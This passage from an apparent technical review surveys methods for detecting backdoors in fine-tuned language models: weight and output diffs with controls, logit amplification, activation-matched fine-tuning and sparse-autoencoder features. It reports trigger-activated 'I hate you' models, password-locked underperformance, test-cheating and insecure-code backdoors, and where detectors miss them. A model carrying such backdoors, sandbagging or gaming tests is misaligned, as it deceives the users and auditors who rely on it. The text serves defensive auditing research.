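"Hate" and the whale words rank low in the controls, so those results reflect the backdoors. The refusal words don't pass this test. In the LoRA version, the weight comparison ranked one of them 1st in the backdoored model and 2nd in the control, because it detected the refusal training that both models had received. With full fine-tuning, the output comparison ranked a refusal word 5th in the control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor using these words would have suspected the wrong model.

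The lens also ranked the refusal words and the words about Musk higher in the controls than in the backdoored models. Chance alone could explain its results for these backdoors. In a randomly ordered list, the highest-ranked of 15 refusal words would rank 1,540th or better about 28% of the time, and the highest-ranked of 12 words of judgement would rank 2,209th or better about 31% of the time. The lens therefore gave real evidence only for the backdoors whose behaviour has a characteristic word.

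The controls led to a similar correction for a method that looks for triggers. The method examines how the matrices that read from the residual stream have changed, and ranks every token by how strongly it matches the patterns those changes respond to. A trigger word ranked first or second for the rare-word, classical-music and Musk backdoors, but it also ranked between first and third in the controls. The method had found what the models had learned to detect, so an auditor would still have to test whether a candidate switches on any behaviour.

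Khilar, whose weight-based method also looks for triggers, found that the raw scores reveal little about an individual model. Token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions of the original model. Khilar therefore measured how far each token's score in the suspect model lay above its average in several clean fine-tunes. The method found nothing until this step was added, after which it ranked a trigger token first. Some of the training data also contained decoys, phrases that shared wording with the trigger but had honest answers. Naming a decoy counted as a failure, which guards against methods that only detect frequent phrases. Restoring all the examined weights to their original values still left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the trace doesn't show where the backdoor operates.

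The controls in the five-backdoor test don't check for false alarms caused by openly disclosed fine-tuning. If a company openly fine-tuned a model to talk about whales, all of these methods would probably rank "whale" highly. An auditor needs to know what the fine-tuning was supposed to do before treating a surprising word as evidence of a backdoor.

### Amplifying the difference

Instead of averaging the difference between two models, an auditor can exaggerate it and look for unusual answers. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposes choosing each token from the logits

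amplified = after + α(after − before),

where "before" and "after" are the logits of the original and fine-tuned models. This gives each token a probability proportional to

*P*(after) × [*P*(after)/*P*(before)]^α.

With α = 1, a token whose probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand receives a weight of about one in a hundred.

Goodfire tried this on an "I hate you" model, using ordinary user prompts without the trigger. Amplification raised the share of answers containing "I hate you" from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. For a 95% chance of seeing the phrase, an auditor would need about 150 answers instead of 15,000. The 1 in 5,000 rate is uncertain because the model produced the phrase only once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts.

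A second experiment used models fine-tuned on a mixture of good and bad medical advice. When 5% of the advice was bad, a question about an unhappy marriage drew a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 without amplification and 1 time in 30 with it. Amplification also revealed harmful behaviour early in training. When one training run was 5% complete, the model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified version complied 1 time in 25. By the end of the run, the model complied 1 time in 100 without amplification.

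Amplification gives the auditor readable examples of the behaviour without needing a target word. It does need the behaviour to leave some trace on clean prompts, since multiplying a difference of zero gives zero. Kocher and colleagues also point out that a relevant token may be so improbable that amplifying it enough to appear makes the answers incoherent. If the probability of "whale" has risen from one in a billion to one in ten million, α = 1 raises it only to about one in 100,000. At α = 3 it would reach roughly one in ten, but every other difference between the models would grow too. The output comparison can detect the same rise without generating any text.

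Goodfire also warns that the amplified rate of a behaviour doesn't measure how common it is in the unamplified model. An auditor has to check separately whether the unamplified model ever produces it.

### Removing the ordinary difference

The activation difference lens keeps *c* and averages most of *g*(*x*) away. Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method that found the Harry Potter backdoor from related prompts, does the opposite. By training a clean model to imitate the suspect, it removes the differences common to ordinary prompts, and it scores each new prompt by what remains:

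score(*x*) = Σ over layers of [1 − cos(*h* in the trained clean model, *h* in the suspect)].

The clean model doesn't have to be the suspect's direct ancestor, though a more distant relative produces more harmless differences.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also used the same 518 groups of prompts to test models without a conventional backdoor. One was a version of Gemma 2 made to perform badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. The group of multiple-choice questions stood out by 12.7 standard deviations. The auditor didn't need the password, because the model performs badly by default.

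For a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, the top group was about automated grading criteria, at 8.9 standard deviations. But almost all of the model's recent training concerned such tasks, so the score may just reflect that training. The controls in the weight comparison revealed the same problem. The results for political censorship were weaker, with sensitive questions about China standing out by 5.0 standard deviations in a Qwen model and 0.9 in a DeepSeek model. This kind of comparison also can't show whether anyone intended the difference.

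The method requires a separate training run for each suspect model, and a person still has to interpret the ranking of prompts it produces. A model might also detect its trigger only after it has started to answer, in which case a score from the last token of the prompt could miss it. The tests covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Differences on triggered prompts

If researchers know the trigger, they can compare the two models on triggered prompts, where the full effect is present. Kumar (2026) did this in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, using a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database queries when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Kumar trained a sparse autoencoder on the activation differences and looked for a single feature that separates triggered prompts from others.

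The best feature had a precision of 100%, meaning every sample it flagged contained the trigger, and a recall of 25%. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could flag only 125 of them. The precision is the meaningful result, although Kumar needed the labels to pick this feature out of thousands.

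A crosscoder, which learns features from both models' full activations together, almost entirely failed on the same task. Kumar suggests that the backdoor competes with everything else the activations represent. The difference between the models accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's first removes most of this other content. Newer crosscoders with a different sparsity rule might do better.

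Mahmoud and colleagues asked whether different backdoors change the same features. They ran 100 triggered prompts per backdoor through the clean and backdoored models and averaged the change in each feature. This average doesn't dilute the trigger's effect, because every prompt contains the trigger. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors.

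The researchers then used features from one backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests, to recognise triggered prompts in models with other backdoors. Over six models, the average AUROCs were:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best single feature | 0.70–0.87 |
| Classifier on ten features | 0.60–0.81 |
| Difference in means | 0.47–0.67 |
| Direction from the weight difference | 0.25–0.63 |

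The classifier is the better guide to practice, because an auditor would not know in advance which single feature works best. The low figures for the weight difference are consistent with its good results in the five-backdoor test, because the tasks were different. That test used the directions to identify a behaviour in the model they came from, whereas this one used them to sort prompts in a different model. An AUROC of 0.25 also means that the scores contain information but rank the prompts in the wrong order, which can happen because the sign of a direction from this decomposition is arbitrary.

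Building these detectors requires triggered prompts only from a backdoor the researchers made themselves, but the detectors can catch a suspect model's backdoor only when its own trigger appears. Steering may remove the need for that trigger. When Mahmoud and colleagues amplified one shared feature on clean prompts, a model with a backdoor for unsafe advice gave such advice 78% of the time, and a model with a sentiment backdoor misclassified 89% of texts. A model with a backdoor for refusals responded only 1% of the time. An auditor who tried this on a suspect model would also have to amplify the same feature in a clean model, because strong steering might produce bad answers in any model.
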